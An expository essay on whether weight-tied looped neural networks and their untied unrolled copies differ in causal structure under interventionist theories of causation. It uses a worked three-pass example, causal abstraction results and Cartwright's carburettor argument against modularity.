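# Weight-Tied Loops and Untied Unrolled Copies: Do Different Responses to Intervention Make Different Causal Structures?

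## Loops, untied copies and what counts as an intervention

A neural network is a system of simple arithmetic units in which the outputs of some units are the inputs of others. Many networks pass their signals once through a long row of layers. Some pass them several times through a short loop, using the same stored numbers each time. For any number of passes chosen in advance, an engineer can replace the loop with a row of layers that gives the same output for every input. The two networks still respond differently to intervention, because changing one stored number in the loop alters every pass, while changing one in the row alters only one layer. According to an old philosophical idea, a cause is something that could be used to change its effect. On that view, the two networks may have different causal structures even though their outputs are identical, and anyone who thinks that minds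 depend on causal structure has to ask whether the difference matters to minds.

### Weights, activations and passes

A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and usually applies a nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which changes with the input. Training sets the weights beforehand, through many small changes that reduce the network's errors, and they stay fixed while the network runs. A *layer* is a group of units that compute at the same stage, and the activations at one stage together make up the network's *state*.

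Write h for a state, w for a layer's weights and f for the arithmetic that the layer performs. A *weight-tied loop* sends each new state back to the start of the same layer:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁; w), for t = 1, 2, …, n.

Each application is one *pass*. The *untied copy* is a stack of n layers, each with its own weights in its own place in memory:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁; wₜ), where w₁, w₂, …, wₙ all have the same value as w.

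The loop and its untied copy give the same output for every input. Both start from the same h₀, and each pass applies the same arithmetic, with the same numbers, to the current state. So if their states agree after some number of passes, they also agree after the next one, and therefore after every pass, including the last. This argument requires a fixed n. Changing a counter makes the loop run for one more pass, but the copy has no more layers to run. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), a review of feedback in vision, lists this flexibility among the main advantages of loops, since a loop can stop early on an easy image and continue longer on a hard one.

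*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares looped and untied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A loop that runs a block of four layers eight times performs 32 layer evaluations with 3.22 million weights, while an untied transformer with 32 layers has 25.72 million. This untied transformer differs from an untied copy because training could give each of its layers different weights. On a task that required following up to 15 links round a shuffled cycle of 16 nodes, the loop succeeded in all five training runs and the untied network in none. With smaller training steps, the untied network succeeded in four of five. These results concern what training finds, whereas an untied copy has the loop's solution from the start, good or bad, because it is made by copying the finished loop's weights.

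Before each pass, the same design adds a learned list of numbers, called an *iteration embedding*, to mark which pass is under way. Real loops often do this too. The untied copy has to add the same list before the corresponding layer, and its outputs then match the loop's. Because each pass has its own embedding, most of the loop's learned numbers are tied across passes, but a few are not.

Descriptions of the equivalence tend to be unclear about what has happened to the weights. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), unrolling a loop gives a deeper transformer in which each iteration applies the same layers. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) describe a loop with a fixed number of steps as a transformer of that depth "with full parameter tying". Both statements are correct about the function the network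 computes, but they leave open whether the deeper network stores one set of weights or many equal sets. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte are more careful to separate unrolling in time, which only redraws the same machine with its steps in order, from unrolling in space, which lays the steps out as a larger machine with duplicate connections. Once the duplicates exist, one can drop the requirement that they stay equal.

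### What Woodward means by an intervention

*Interventionism* is the view that X causes Y when some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward gave it its standard form in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For example, low air pressure causes both a storm and the falling barometer reading that precedes it. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

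The word "suitable" does a lot of work. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle will still find that low readings go with storms. A drug trial can show recovery after the patients take a useless pill, because being treated raised their spirits. Woodward's definition shuts out both cases. As Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, quote it, a variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y when it meets four conditions:

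1. I causes X.
2. For certain values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

An intervention on X is then the event of I taking one of those values and so fixing the value of X.

The interventionist definition of causation is circular because it relies on interventions, which are themselves defined in terms of causes. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious, since checking the four conditions for an intervention requires no information about whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Drouet raise a different objection, that an interventionist can justify the claim that intervention I causes X only by a further intervention on I, which needs another, and so on without end. The justification must therefore draw on causal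 knowledge from some other source. For computer programs, that source is usually the programmer, who knows which memory cell an instruction overwrites and which later instructions read it.

Woodward also defines *direct* causation, relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while further interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, explains why "some value" is enough. Petrol in the tank makes no difference to whether an engine starts if the battery is dead, but it is still a cause of starting because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. The definition has to be relative to a set because adding a variable can make a direct cause indirect. For example, x may be a direct cause of z in one set, but act on z only through y once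 the intermediate variable y is added.

Eberhardt uses this relativity to construct two systems with the same three observed variables and the same two hidden ones. Randomising any of the observed variables, alone or together, produces exactly the same statistics in both systems. The systems differ when the interventions include the hidden variables. With the hidden variables and y held at 1, switching x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that z equals 1 from 0.8 to 0.65 in one system but leaves it at 0.8 in the other. So two systems can respond identically to every intervention on one set of variables but differently to interventions on a larger set. A loop and its untied copy behave in much the same way, with the weights in place of the hidden variables.

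### Same outputs, different causes

A *structural causal model* makes such comparisons exact. It consists of a set of variables and an equation for each dependent variable that states how its direct causes determine it, often with an extra term for influences left out of the model. The accompanying graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, in which an intervention that sets X to the value x replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone. This removes the arrows that point into X from the graph. The procedure assumes modularity, which means that one equation can be disrupted without changing the others.

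The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pair of models that agree in everything anyone could observe and disagree about causes. With numbers put in and the extra terms left out, the first model has the equations

Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a rival model:

Y = 2X and Z = 7X.

When X is 1, both models give Y = 2 and Z = 7, and they agree for every other value of X too. If we intervene to set Y to 5 while X stays at 1, the first model gives Z = 1 + 15 = 16. In the second, Z stays at 7 because Y has no influence on it. The models are algebraically equivalent and have the same solutions, but they give different results under intervention, and for an interventionist those results are what the equations are about. A list of outputs, however long, therefore doesn't determine a system's causal structure.

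### Three ways to interfere with a network

In the equation hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁; w) there are three things that somebody could change.

A *state intervention* sets an activation, or a whole state, to a chosen value at one pass and leaves all the weights alone. Researchers do this routinely and call it activation patching. Sesodia and colleagues ran their loop on one starting node, stopped it after a given pass, and overwrote part of its state with the state from a run with a different starting node. They then let the remaining passes finish, to check that the answer depended on the intermediate states. A loop and its untied copy respond identically to any state intervention at corresponding passes. The earlier proof applies from the altered state onward, because the remaining passes do the same arithmetic with the same numbers.

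A *weight intervention* changes the value of a stored weight and affects every later computation that uses it. In the loop, an intervention made before the run begins changes all n equations. In the untied copy, a change to w₂ alters only the second equation.

Finally, a *single-pass weight change* alters the weight's value in one pass only. Suppose a processor fetches w from memory at each pass, and a stray electrical pulse flips one digit during the second fetch. The second pass uses the wrong value, but the number in memory is still correct, so the third pass uses the right value on a state that the error has already altered.

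Training makes weight interventions all the time, and there the contrast has practical consequences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, analyse how far one training update moves a network's output. Let Gₜ be the update that pass t would ask for if it had weights of its own, and let Uₜ be the sensitivity of the output to a small change in the weights as used in pass t. To a first approximation, and leaving aside the size of the training step, the output of an untied stack with three layers moves by

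U₁G₁ + U₂G₂ + U₃G₃.

In a loop, the three requests add up to a single update, which all three passes then read, so the output moves by

(U₁ + U₂ + U₃)(G₁ + G₂ + G₃).

That is nine products where the stack had three. The six extra products make little difference if the passes' contributions point in unrelated directions, but if they all point the same way, the loop's output can move three times as far, or up to R times as far with R passes. Li and colleagues changed the scaling of their looped networks to limit this effect. Their formula also connects two of the interventions. Uₜ measures the effect of changing the weights in a single pass, and the sum of the Uₜ measures the effect of changing the loop's shared weights, at least for small changes.

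*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a *hard* intervention as one that fixes a variable's value and a *soft* intervention as one that replaces the mechanism that produces it. Either is *atomic* if it targets only one variable. If the variables are the states, a state intervention is hard and atomic in both networks. Changing one layer's weights in the untied copy is soft and atomic, but changing the loop's weights is soft and not atomic, because it replaces the mechanisms of n variables at once.

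A causal graph can also include the mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives every ordinary variable exactly one *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) keeps this pairing. A weight-tied loop fits the scheme badly because it has n states but only one set of weights. One fix is to let mₜ stand for the weights as pass t reads them, and to draw the store w above m₁, m₂, …, mₙ as their common cause. In the untied copy, each mₜ has its own store wₜ above it. The two graphs then differ only above the m variables.

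Woodward's third condition clearly distinguishes the untied copy from the loop in the upper part. If X is m₂, the weights as read in the second pass, and Y is the final output, then w₂ can serve as an intervention variable in the untied copy because it affects the output only through m₂. In the loop, w cannot serve as one because it also affects the output through every other pass.

One could fairly argue that the difference is shallow, because each network can produce any pattern of effects that the other can. A single-pass change to m₂ in the loop has the same effect as a change to w₂ in the copy, and n simultaneous changes in the copy can reproduce the effect of changing w in the loop. This argument requires that m₂ can vary by itself, which depends on the machine. A digital processor that fetches its weights afresh on each pass has a physical copy of the weight that can go wrong on that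 pass. If the weight is the resistance of a single wire, nothing in the circuit corresponds to "the resistance as used in pass two". To change the resistance for that pass only, an experimenter would have to alter the wire after the first pass and restore it before the third, which amounts to two weight interventions.

### Shared weights and feedback are separate properties

Whether the same physical units hold a network's state at each pass is a separate question from whether the passes draw on one weight store or several. People often treat feedback and weight sharing as the same property, and the usual examples encourage this because the standard recurrent network has both and the standard feedforward network has neither.

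Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, explicitly separate feedback from weight sharing. They show that a deep network whose layers share weights is equivalent to a shallow recurrent one, and then point out that a recurrent network can also use an independent set of weights at each time step. They trained both kinds of recurrent network to classify small photographs. *Deep Neural Networks using a Single Neuron* (2020) describes an extreme case of feedback without sharing. One artificial neuron receives its own past outputs through delay lines and serves as every unit in every layer in turn, while time-varying signals supply different connection weights for each layer. Under certain constraints, this device is fully equivalent to an ordinary feedforward network.

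| | One weight store | A separate store for each pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Same units hold the state at every pass** | The weight-tied loop. One change to the store alters every pass. | A recurrent network with time-specific weights, as in Liao and Poggio, or the single-neuron device. One change alters one pass. |
| **New units at every pass** | A feedforward stack whose layers all read the same store. One change alters every layer. | The untied copy. One change alters one layer. |

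How a network responds to a weight intervention depends on how many weight stores it has (the columns), not on whether it is recurrent (the rows). A feedforward stack with one store responds like the loop, and a recurrent network with several stores responds like the untied copy.

A network can have "shared weights" in Liao and Poggio's sense and still belong in the right-hand column. They define sharing by a training rule, under which the tied weights start out equal and each receives the sum of all their updates. Weights stored separately can follow that rule and stay equal throughout training. The rows are harder to apply to ordinary hardware than the columns. A graphics chip has no component that is permanently a given unit, and software puts each new state wherever there is free memory. It is easier to check how many copies of the weights are in main memory.

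### The two questions

A system's *intervention profile* is the full list of how it would respond to every intervention in a specified set. The loop and its untied copy have the same profile if the set contains only state interventions, but different profiles if it contains changes to one store at a time. The profiles can be matched again by allowing single-pass changes in the loop and joint changes in the copy. Deciding whether the two systems differ in causal structure therefore requires a reason for preferring one set of interventions to another. Woodward's definition of direct causation doesn't provide one, because it takes the set of variables as given.

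The other question is whether any such difference bears on minds. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as decisive. At their computational level, the algorithm is what counts, and a loop and its untied copy run the same one. At the next level down, which they call intrinsic causal structure, physical re-entry counts, and a feedforward network can lack it even if it appears to perform the right computation. Much of the existing argument is over which of these two levels is decisive. It includes the unfolding argument, which uses the equivalence of recurrent and feedforward networks against theories that require feedback. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) compares a small recurrent machine with a version laid out over separate nodes,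 and leaves open whether the persistent part matters to consciousness.

These disputes are about the rows of the table. So far there is no reason for a theory that requires feedback to distinguish the columns, because a loop with several weight stores has as much feedback as a loop with one. The columns are also harder to connect with a mind than the rows. A network reuses the same units while it runs, but nobody changes the weights during an ordinary run. So if the number of stores makes a difference to a mind, it does so through alterations that never take place.

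## A three-pass network worked by hand

A network with one unit and three passes is small enough to work out with pen and paper, and it already has most of the features that make loops and untied copies hard to compare. Its state is a single number that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the state by a weight and adds 1:

hₜ = wₜhₜ₋₁ + 1, with h₀ = 1.

If every weight is 0.5, the states after the three passes are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The weight-tied loop stores one 0.5 and uses it three times, while the untied copy stores three, one for each pass. The network has no nonlinear function, so it only multiplies and adds.

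### The effect of changing a weight

Raising the loop's weight to 0.6 before the run starts increases the output from 1.875 to 2.176. Raising one layer's weight by the same amount in the copy has a much smaller effect.

| Weight raised to 0.6 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ (output) | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0 |
| Copy, layer 1 only | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.025 |
| Copy, layer 2 only | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 0.075 |
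| Copy, layer 3 only | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.05 | 0.175 |
| The loop's single weight | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.176 | 0.301 |

The extra 0.1 has a larger effect in later layers, for two reasons. It multiplies the state that reaches the layer, and the states grow from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75. Each remaining layer then halves the resulting change. Layer 1 therefore contributes 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and layer 3, which has no layers after it, contributes 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.175.

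The three single-layer rises add up to 0.275, which is 0.026 short of the loop's rise. To see where the rest comes from, write the output in terms of the weights:

h₃ = 1 + w₃ + w₂w₃ + w₁w₂w₃.

Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which the three weights differ from 0.5. Multiplying out gives the exact rise in the output:

0.25d₁ + 0.75d₂ + 1.75d₃ + 0.5d₁d₂ + 0.5d₁d₃ + 1.5d₂d₃ + d₁d₂d₃.

If only one layer changes, only one of the first three terms is nonzero, and the rest are zero. In the loop the three d's are always equal, so changing the weight makes all seven terms nonzero. With d = 0.1, the single terms add up to 0.275, the products of two add up to 0.025 and the product of three is 0.001. The products are called *cross terms*, and they arise because a layer with a raised weight multiplies a state that an earlier raised weight has already enlarged.

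The same holds for any number of passes and for nonlinear networks, as long as the derivatives exist. Let F(w₁, …, wₙ) be the copy's output. The loop's output is the same function with every weight equal, G(w) = F(w, …, w), and the chain rule gives

dG/dw = ∂F/∂w₁ + ∂F/∂w₂ + … + ∂F/∂wₙ.

So for small changes, the effect of changing a tied weight is approximately the sum of the effects of changing each layer separately. Training uses the same relationship to compute the gradient of a shared weight. The cross terms contain at least two small factors, so they shrink faster than the sum as the change gets smaller. Raising the loop's weight to 0.51 raises the output by 0.02775, and cross terms make up about 1% of that increase. They make up 9% when the weight is raised to 0.6, and more than a third when it is raised to 1.0.

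The effects of changing the loop's weight can also cancel. A two-pass version with a weight of −0.6 outputs 0.76, and changing the weight to −0.4 leaves the output the same. In the copy, the same change lowers the output by 0.12 when made only in layer 1 and raises it by 0.08 when made only in layer 2. When both layers change, a cross term of 0.04 brings the total change to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more thorough cancellation, in which a variable acts on an effect along two routes that offset each other for every value. Such a variable is a direct cause of the effect but not a *total cause*, which requires that some intervention on the variable alone would change the effect. The loop's weight is still a total cause of the output, since setting it to 0 changes the output to 1. But an experimenter who tried only the change from −0.6 to −0.4 would conclude that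 the weight has no effect on the output.

If we know how the copy responds to every combination of weights, we can find the loop's responses by setting the weights equal. But the loop's responses don't determine the copy's, because many different functions F become the same G when their arguments are equal. For instance, if the three layers swapped their influence on the output, the loop's curve would be the same.

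### Three causal models of the same two networks

There are at least three reasonable ways to put these networks into a causal model.

The simplest model has only the states as variables, with equations of the form hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + 1. The weight 0.5 and the added 1 are both constants. Both networks have the graph h₀ → h₁ → h₂ → h₃, and every intervention on a state has the same result in both. For example, setting h₁ to 3 makes h₂ 2.5 and h₃ 2.25. Changing a weight in this model means rewriting equations rather than setting a variable. In the loop, a single weight change rewrites all three equations at once, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has used cases of this sort to argue against modularity.

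A richer model includes the weights as variables. The loop then has one weight node, w, with arrows to h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the copy has three weight nodes with one arrow each. Woodward's test for direct causation confirms the loop's extra arrows. Raising w to 0.6 while holding h₂ at 1.75 still moves the output from 1.875 to 2.05, so w acts on the last state directly as well as through the earlier ones.

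The copy also gives 2.05 when only its third weight changes. For a single input, state interventions can give the loop all the flexibility it seems to lack. For example, setting h₂ to 1.9 in the loop gives an output of 1.95, the same as changing the weight of layer 2 in the copy to 0.6. But if both networks start from 3 instead of 1, the altered copy passes through 2.5 and 2.5 to 2.25, while the loop with h₂ held at 1.9 still outputs 1.95. The outputs differ because setting h₂ removes its dependence on the previous state, while changing the weight only alters that dependence.

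The third model indexes the weights by time. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes a particle that stays where it is until something moves it, with the equation Position[t] := Position[t−1]. Here ":=" means that the equation holds however the earlier position came about, so moving the particle at one time changes its position at every later time. A number in memory behaves the same way. Let w[t] be the number in the loop's store at pass t, so that w[2] := w[1] and w[3] := w[2]. The number as pass t reads it is still mₜ.

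Changing the store just before pass two sets both w[2] and w[3] to 0.6, so the states are 1.5, 1.9 and 2.14. A single-pass weight change at pass two sets m₂ to 0.6 but does not change the store, so the states are 1.5, 1.9 and 1.95. Changing layer 2 of the copy also gives 1.95. In the loop, raising the stored weight before pass one, two or three gives a final state of 2.176, 2.14 or 2.05. In the copy, the timing of a change matters only in whether it comes before or after the layer has run.

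With dated weights, both graphs have one weight node per pass and an arrow from each weight node to a state. The loop also has arrows from w[1] to w[2] and from w[2] to w[3], which the copy lacks. The copy's stored numbers persist too, but each layer reads its own number only once. The loop's single weight node with three effects is therefore shorthand for a value that persists while three passes use it. An experimenter who can change the stored weight between passes can give the loop any sequence of weights, including 0.5, 0.6, 0.5. The loop's weight interventions are more limited than the copy's only if each one has to last for the whole run.

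### When one causal model is a coarse version of another

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact test that we can use to check whether the loop is a simplified description of the copy, in the way that temperature is a simplified description of moving molecules. The test needs one translation from states of the detailed model to states of the coarse model, and another from permitted interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if intervening on the detailed model and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the coarse model.

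Every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, and the translation must preserve order. If one intervention adds settings to another, its translation must either add settings to the other's translation or be identical to it. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate the ordering with a room with two light bulbs. Removing one bulb is a step towards removing both, so a good coarse model shouldn't require anyone to put the first bulb back along the way.

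Suppose the copy is the detailed model and the loop is the coarse one, and the only permitted weight interventions on the copy set all three weights to the same value x. We translate each of these into setting w to x in the loop. The loop then passes the test. Setting all the copy's weights to 0.6 gives 1.6, 1.96 and 2.176, as in the loop, and the values still match if we also set a state. Every weight intervention on the loop therefore corresponds to setting all three of the copy's weights to the same value.

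The converse fails, as we can see by allowing one more intervention, which sets only w₁ to 0.6. This is part of setting all three weights to 0.6, so it must translate to either "do nothing" or "set w to 0.6", as the loop has no intervention in between. Doing nothing gives an output of 1.875 and setting w gives 2.176, but the copy's output is 1.9. Changing only a later layer has no matching translation at all. With only w₂ set to 0.6, the copy's first two states are 1.5 and 1.9, which a loop could produce only with a weight of 0.5 in pass one and 0.6 in pass two. If only the final output counted, a loop weight of about 0.527 would match the copy's 1.95, but the loop's first two states would be 1.53 and 1.80.

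Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their own examples depend on the permitted interventions in this way, and would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed. One of their theorems covers linear systems that repeat the same step until they settle, and justifies replacing the whole history with a model of the final, settled values. The three-pass loop would be such a system if it never stopped, and its state would settle at 2. The interventions permitted in the theorem hold a variable at one value at *every* time step. A model of the settled state cannot represent a disturbance at a single step, just as the loop cannot represent a weight that differs in a single pass.

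Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too permissive. In one of their counterexamples, X₂ takes its value from X₁ in the first model, like the dated weights of a two-pass loop, while X₁ and X₂ are independent in the second, like the separate weights of the loop's copy. If the only permitted interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern accept that the two models work the same way under those interventions, but object that two different models shouldn't both be higher-level descriptions of each other. They trace the problem to the freedom to pair a setting of one variable with a setting of two.

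They fix this by letting the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. An intervention leaves open the set of states in which the chosen variables have the chosen values. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if the translation maps the detailed intervention's set exactly onto the coarse intervention's set. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts this stricter notion, also because exact transformation is arguably too flexible.

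The loop still qualifies as an abstraction of the copy under this rule if the copy's weights start out equal and no permitted intervention makes them differ. It fails the most demanding version, *constructive abstraction*, which requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate cluster of detailed variables and counts every intervention that has a counterpart, permitted or not. Suppose the loop's weight w summarises the copy's three weights, and each state stands for itself. Setting the three weights to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 then corresponds to setting w to some number x, whatever rule combines them. No value of x produces the copy's first state of 1.5 and its second of 1.9.

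This argument doesn't cover translations in which the loop's weight depends on the copy's states as well as its weights. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that a weaker notion, *strong abstraction*, is equivalent to constructive abstraction apart from minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong and not constructive. A contrived enough translation might therefore still qualify as a strong abstraction, though it would have little to do with the ordinary idea that the loop's weight is what the copy's three weights have in common.

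Treating the copy as a coarse version of the loop does not work, for a simpler reason. Beckers and Halpern require every coarse state to be the translation of some detailed state, and no state of the loop corresponds naturally to three unequal weights.

### Does interventionism favour one set of variables?

Woodward's definition of direct causation leaves that choice open, but he has also proposed seven criteria for choosing variables, which Rice (2024) sets out and criticises in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*. Three of them bear directly on the weights. There should be a clear answer to what would happen if someone changed the variable, the change should have unambiguous effects, and it should be possible in principle to change each variable independently of the others.

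These criteria count against describing the copy with a single variable for its average weight. Raising any one layer's weight by 0.1 raises the average by the same amount, but the output rises by 0.025, 0.075 or 0.175 depending on the layer. Medicine had a similar problem with total cholesterol, which adds together two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease. As a result, some experiments found that raising the total increased heart disease and others that it reduced it. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that total cholesterol was unsuitable as a cause in such studies because an instruction to change it is ambiguous. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can work in a linear system if every variable in the average has the same total effect on the variables downstream. The copy's layers are far from meeting this condition, since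 their effects are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 7.

The copy's three weights can be changed independently, which supports giving each its own variable. The loop stores a single weight, which can't be held at both 0.5 and 0.6, so the same criterion supports only one variable for it, provided that the variable stands for the weight throughout the run. If the weights belong in the model at all, Woodward's criteria therefore favour different graphs for the two networks.

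The harder step is showing that the weights belong in the model. As Rice explains, Woodward judges variables by how well they serve an aim of inquiry, in his case causal explanation. The states are enough to explain how this input led to this output through the intermediate steps, but the model has to include the weights to explain why the network computes this function and not another. Both are causal explanations, and the criteria don't rank them.

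The claim that the loop has only one weight to change depends on an assumption about what could vary. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* illustrates this with a train that can reach a station by either of two tracks. Someone pulls a lever that sends it down the right-hand track. If there could only ever be one train, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" exclude each other, so they shouldn't be separate variables. In that case, the standard analysis implies that pulling the lever didn't cause the train to arrive. If there could have been a second train, the two are separate variables, and the same analysis implies that pulling the lever was a cause. Similarly, "the weight at pass two" and "the weight at pass three" are separate variables if the stored number could change between passes, and otherwise they are one variable.

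Some philosophers would settle such cases by allowing only serious possibilities into a model. McDonald points out that if what counts as serious depends on human interests, then facts about what actually caused what do too. A memory error in one pass is a serious possibility to an engineer who designs chips for satellites and a negligible one to most users, but it would be odd if the loop had a different causal structure for each of them.

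Woodward's own standard for a possible intervention is permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the moon's effect on the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by some other route, but Woodward still counts the intervention as possible because Newton's theory determines what would follow. By that standard, a single-pass change is possible even in a loop whose weight is the resistance of a single wire, since we can calculate the resulting output, 1.95. The networks then differ causally in which changes carry over to later passes, as in the model with dated weights, and no longer in which changes are possible.

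The number of weight nodes is also less definite than it seems. Spirtes shows that one causal system can have two equally complete descriptions in which different interventions look local. Suppose two particles are at positions 2 and 3. We can replace the positions with two mixtures, C (twice the first position plus the second) and D (the first plus twice the second). Moving only the first particle to 0 changes C from 7 to 3 and D from 8 to 6, so an intervention that changes one variable in the first description changes two in the second. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general and takes it to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables.

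We can treat the copy's three weights the same way, replacing them with their average and two differences, w₂ − w₁ and w₃ − w₂. We can recover the three weights from these numbers. Changing the average from 0.5 to 0.6 while the differences stay at 0 is now an intervention on one variable with three effects, and it raises the output to 2.176, as in the loop. This change was ambiguous when the model included only the average, but adding the differences removes the ambiguity. Raising only layer 2's weight now means intervening on all three variables.

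The fact that w₁, w₂ and w₃ sit in different places in memory gives only limited support for calling them the real variables. Spirtes makes a similar point about the particles, which occupy different regions of space. Many of the properties that scientists study, such as inflation and national income, don't occupy separate regions, and real actions often change several variables together. One line of code can likewise add 0.1 to every layer of the copy. But no smooth, reversible redescription of this kind turns three independent quantities into one. For changes that last the whole run, the loop's weights can vary in one dimension and the copy's in three. This describes the difference better than a count of arrows does, and Spirtes's argument doesn't undermine it.

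It doesn't show that the model had to include weights. Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) argues that Woodward's account lacks effective constraints on variables, so it can't show why high-level explanations are sometimes the best ones. Rice wants modellers to give more consideration to the measurements and mathematical techniques available to them, and warns against reading much metaphysics into the resulting variables. Availability doesn't settle whether to include the weights here, because an engineer can read and overwrite both activations and stored weights. Interventionism gives a definite verdict once someone has specified which quantities may vary and for how long. The two networks differ under most specifications that let the weights vary, but interventionism doesn't require letting them vary.

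### The copy's weights have a common source

The three weights in the copy are equal because somebody copied them from the loop. If many such pairs of networks were trained separately, the weights would differ from pair to pair but be equal within each copy. Causal modellers generally assume that variables with no causal connection are statistically independent, and one of Woodward's criteria is that variables should satisfy this assumption. The graph with three unconnected weight nodes violates it. To be complete, the graph needs another node, s, for the number that the engineer copied, with arrows to w₁, w₂ and w₃. But then the copy, like the loop, has a single node whose value reaches all three passes, and the contrast between them seems to disappear.

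Some of the difference between the loop and the copy returns when we consider the timing of a change. If the engineer had raised s to 0.6 before making the copy, the copy's output would be 2.176. Raising s in the original loop afterwards leaves the copy's output at 1.875. In the loop, a change to s affects the output at any time until the last pass reads s. An intervention on w₂ also overrides the value layer 2 inherited from s and leaves the other layers' weights unchanged.

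The objection has more force against loops that run on digital processors, since each fetch from memory copies the weight. Both networks then have one source and three copies, and both respond alike to a change in the source before copying and to a change in one of the copies afterward. The difference is that the untied copy's weights are copied before the run and the loop's during it. A loop whose weight is the resistance of a wire makes no copies, so the objection doesn't apply to it. A processor that fetched all three readings before pass one and kept them separate would in effect build an untied copy at the start of every run.

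## The carburettor: one physical feature in several causal laws

Weight tying saves memory by using one stored number in several places. Mechanical engineers similarly save metal and space by making one part serve several purposes. Nancy Cartwright uses such machines to argue that modularity can fail in ordinary causal systems. One of her examples is a carburettor in which the shape of a single chamber appears in several causal laws, much as a shared weight appears in several places in a network.

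### Four laws and one chamber

A carburettor mixes petrol with air for a car's engine. The pistons suck air through a narrow passage, the venturi, where the pressure drops, and the low pressure draws petrol out of a nozzle. Pressing the accelerator opens the throttle valve wider, which speeds up the air and draws in more petrol. In *Causation* (2004), Cartwright took this description from an illustrated book about machines and extracted four causal laws for the petrol that enters the chamber before ignition.

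| Effect | Direct causes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol in the chamber | Pumped petrol, airflow, petrol leaving the emulsion tube | α, α′ |
| Airflow | Air pressure in the chamber | β |
| Petrol leaving the emulsion tube | Petrol in the tube, air pressure in the chamber | γ |
| Air pressure in the chamber | Suction of the pistons, throttle setting | σ |

The parameters determine how strongly the causes act, and all five depend on the geometry of the chamber. Changing one of the laws would require redesigning the carburettor, which would change the other laws too. The laws are "harnessed together", as Cartwright puts it, so modularity fails.

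Suppose a driver wants faster acceleration and widens the venturi to let more petrol through. Cartwright thinks this would probably have the opposite effect, because the width also affects the drop in air pressure, which affects how much petrol the air can draw from the nozzle. She contrasts the carburettor with a circuit that Judea Pearl used as an illustration, in which every causal connection had its own physical mechanism. Few machines are built that way, because separate mechanisms waste space and materials.

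Cartwright still sees a use for modularity. In a modular system, we can ask how much an effect would change if someone intervened on its cause and get a clear answer. She denies only that all causal systems are modular. In her view, the word "cause" covers many different relations that have no interesting feature in common.

Cartwright's earlier example, in *Modularity* (2001), was a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it closes a circuit, an electromagnet then pulls a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever pushes out the toast rack and also breaks the circuit. One form of modularity requires every effect to have its own cause, which affects the rest of the system only through that effect. But the rack is bolted to the lever and moves exactly as the lever does, so it seems that no cause could move only the rack.

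In the three-pass network, where each state is half the previous one plus 1, the stored 0.5 corresponds to the chamber. It appears in the law for every pass, so raising it to 0.6 for the whole run changes all three laws. The untied copy is more like Pearl's circuit, with a separate 0.5 for each law.

The loop is a weaker counterexample to modularity than the carburettor because its passes run one after another, while the carburettor's laws all hold at once. An engineer can change the stored weight between passes, but can't change the chamber's geometry for one law and not the others while air and petrol are flowing through it together. A less important difference is that the carburettor's parameters are five different functions of one geometry, while the loop uses the same number three times.

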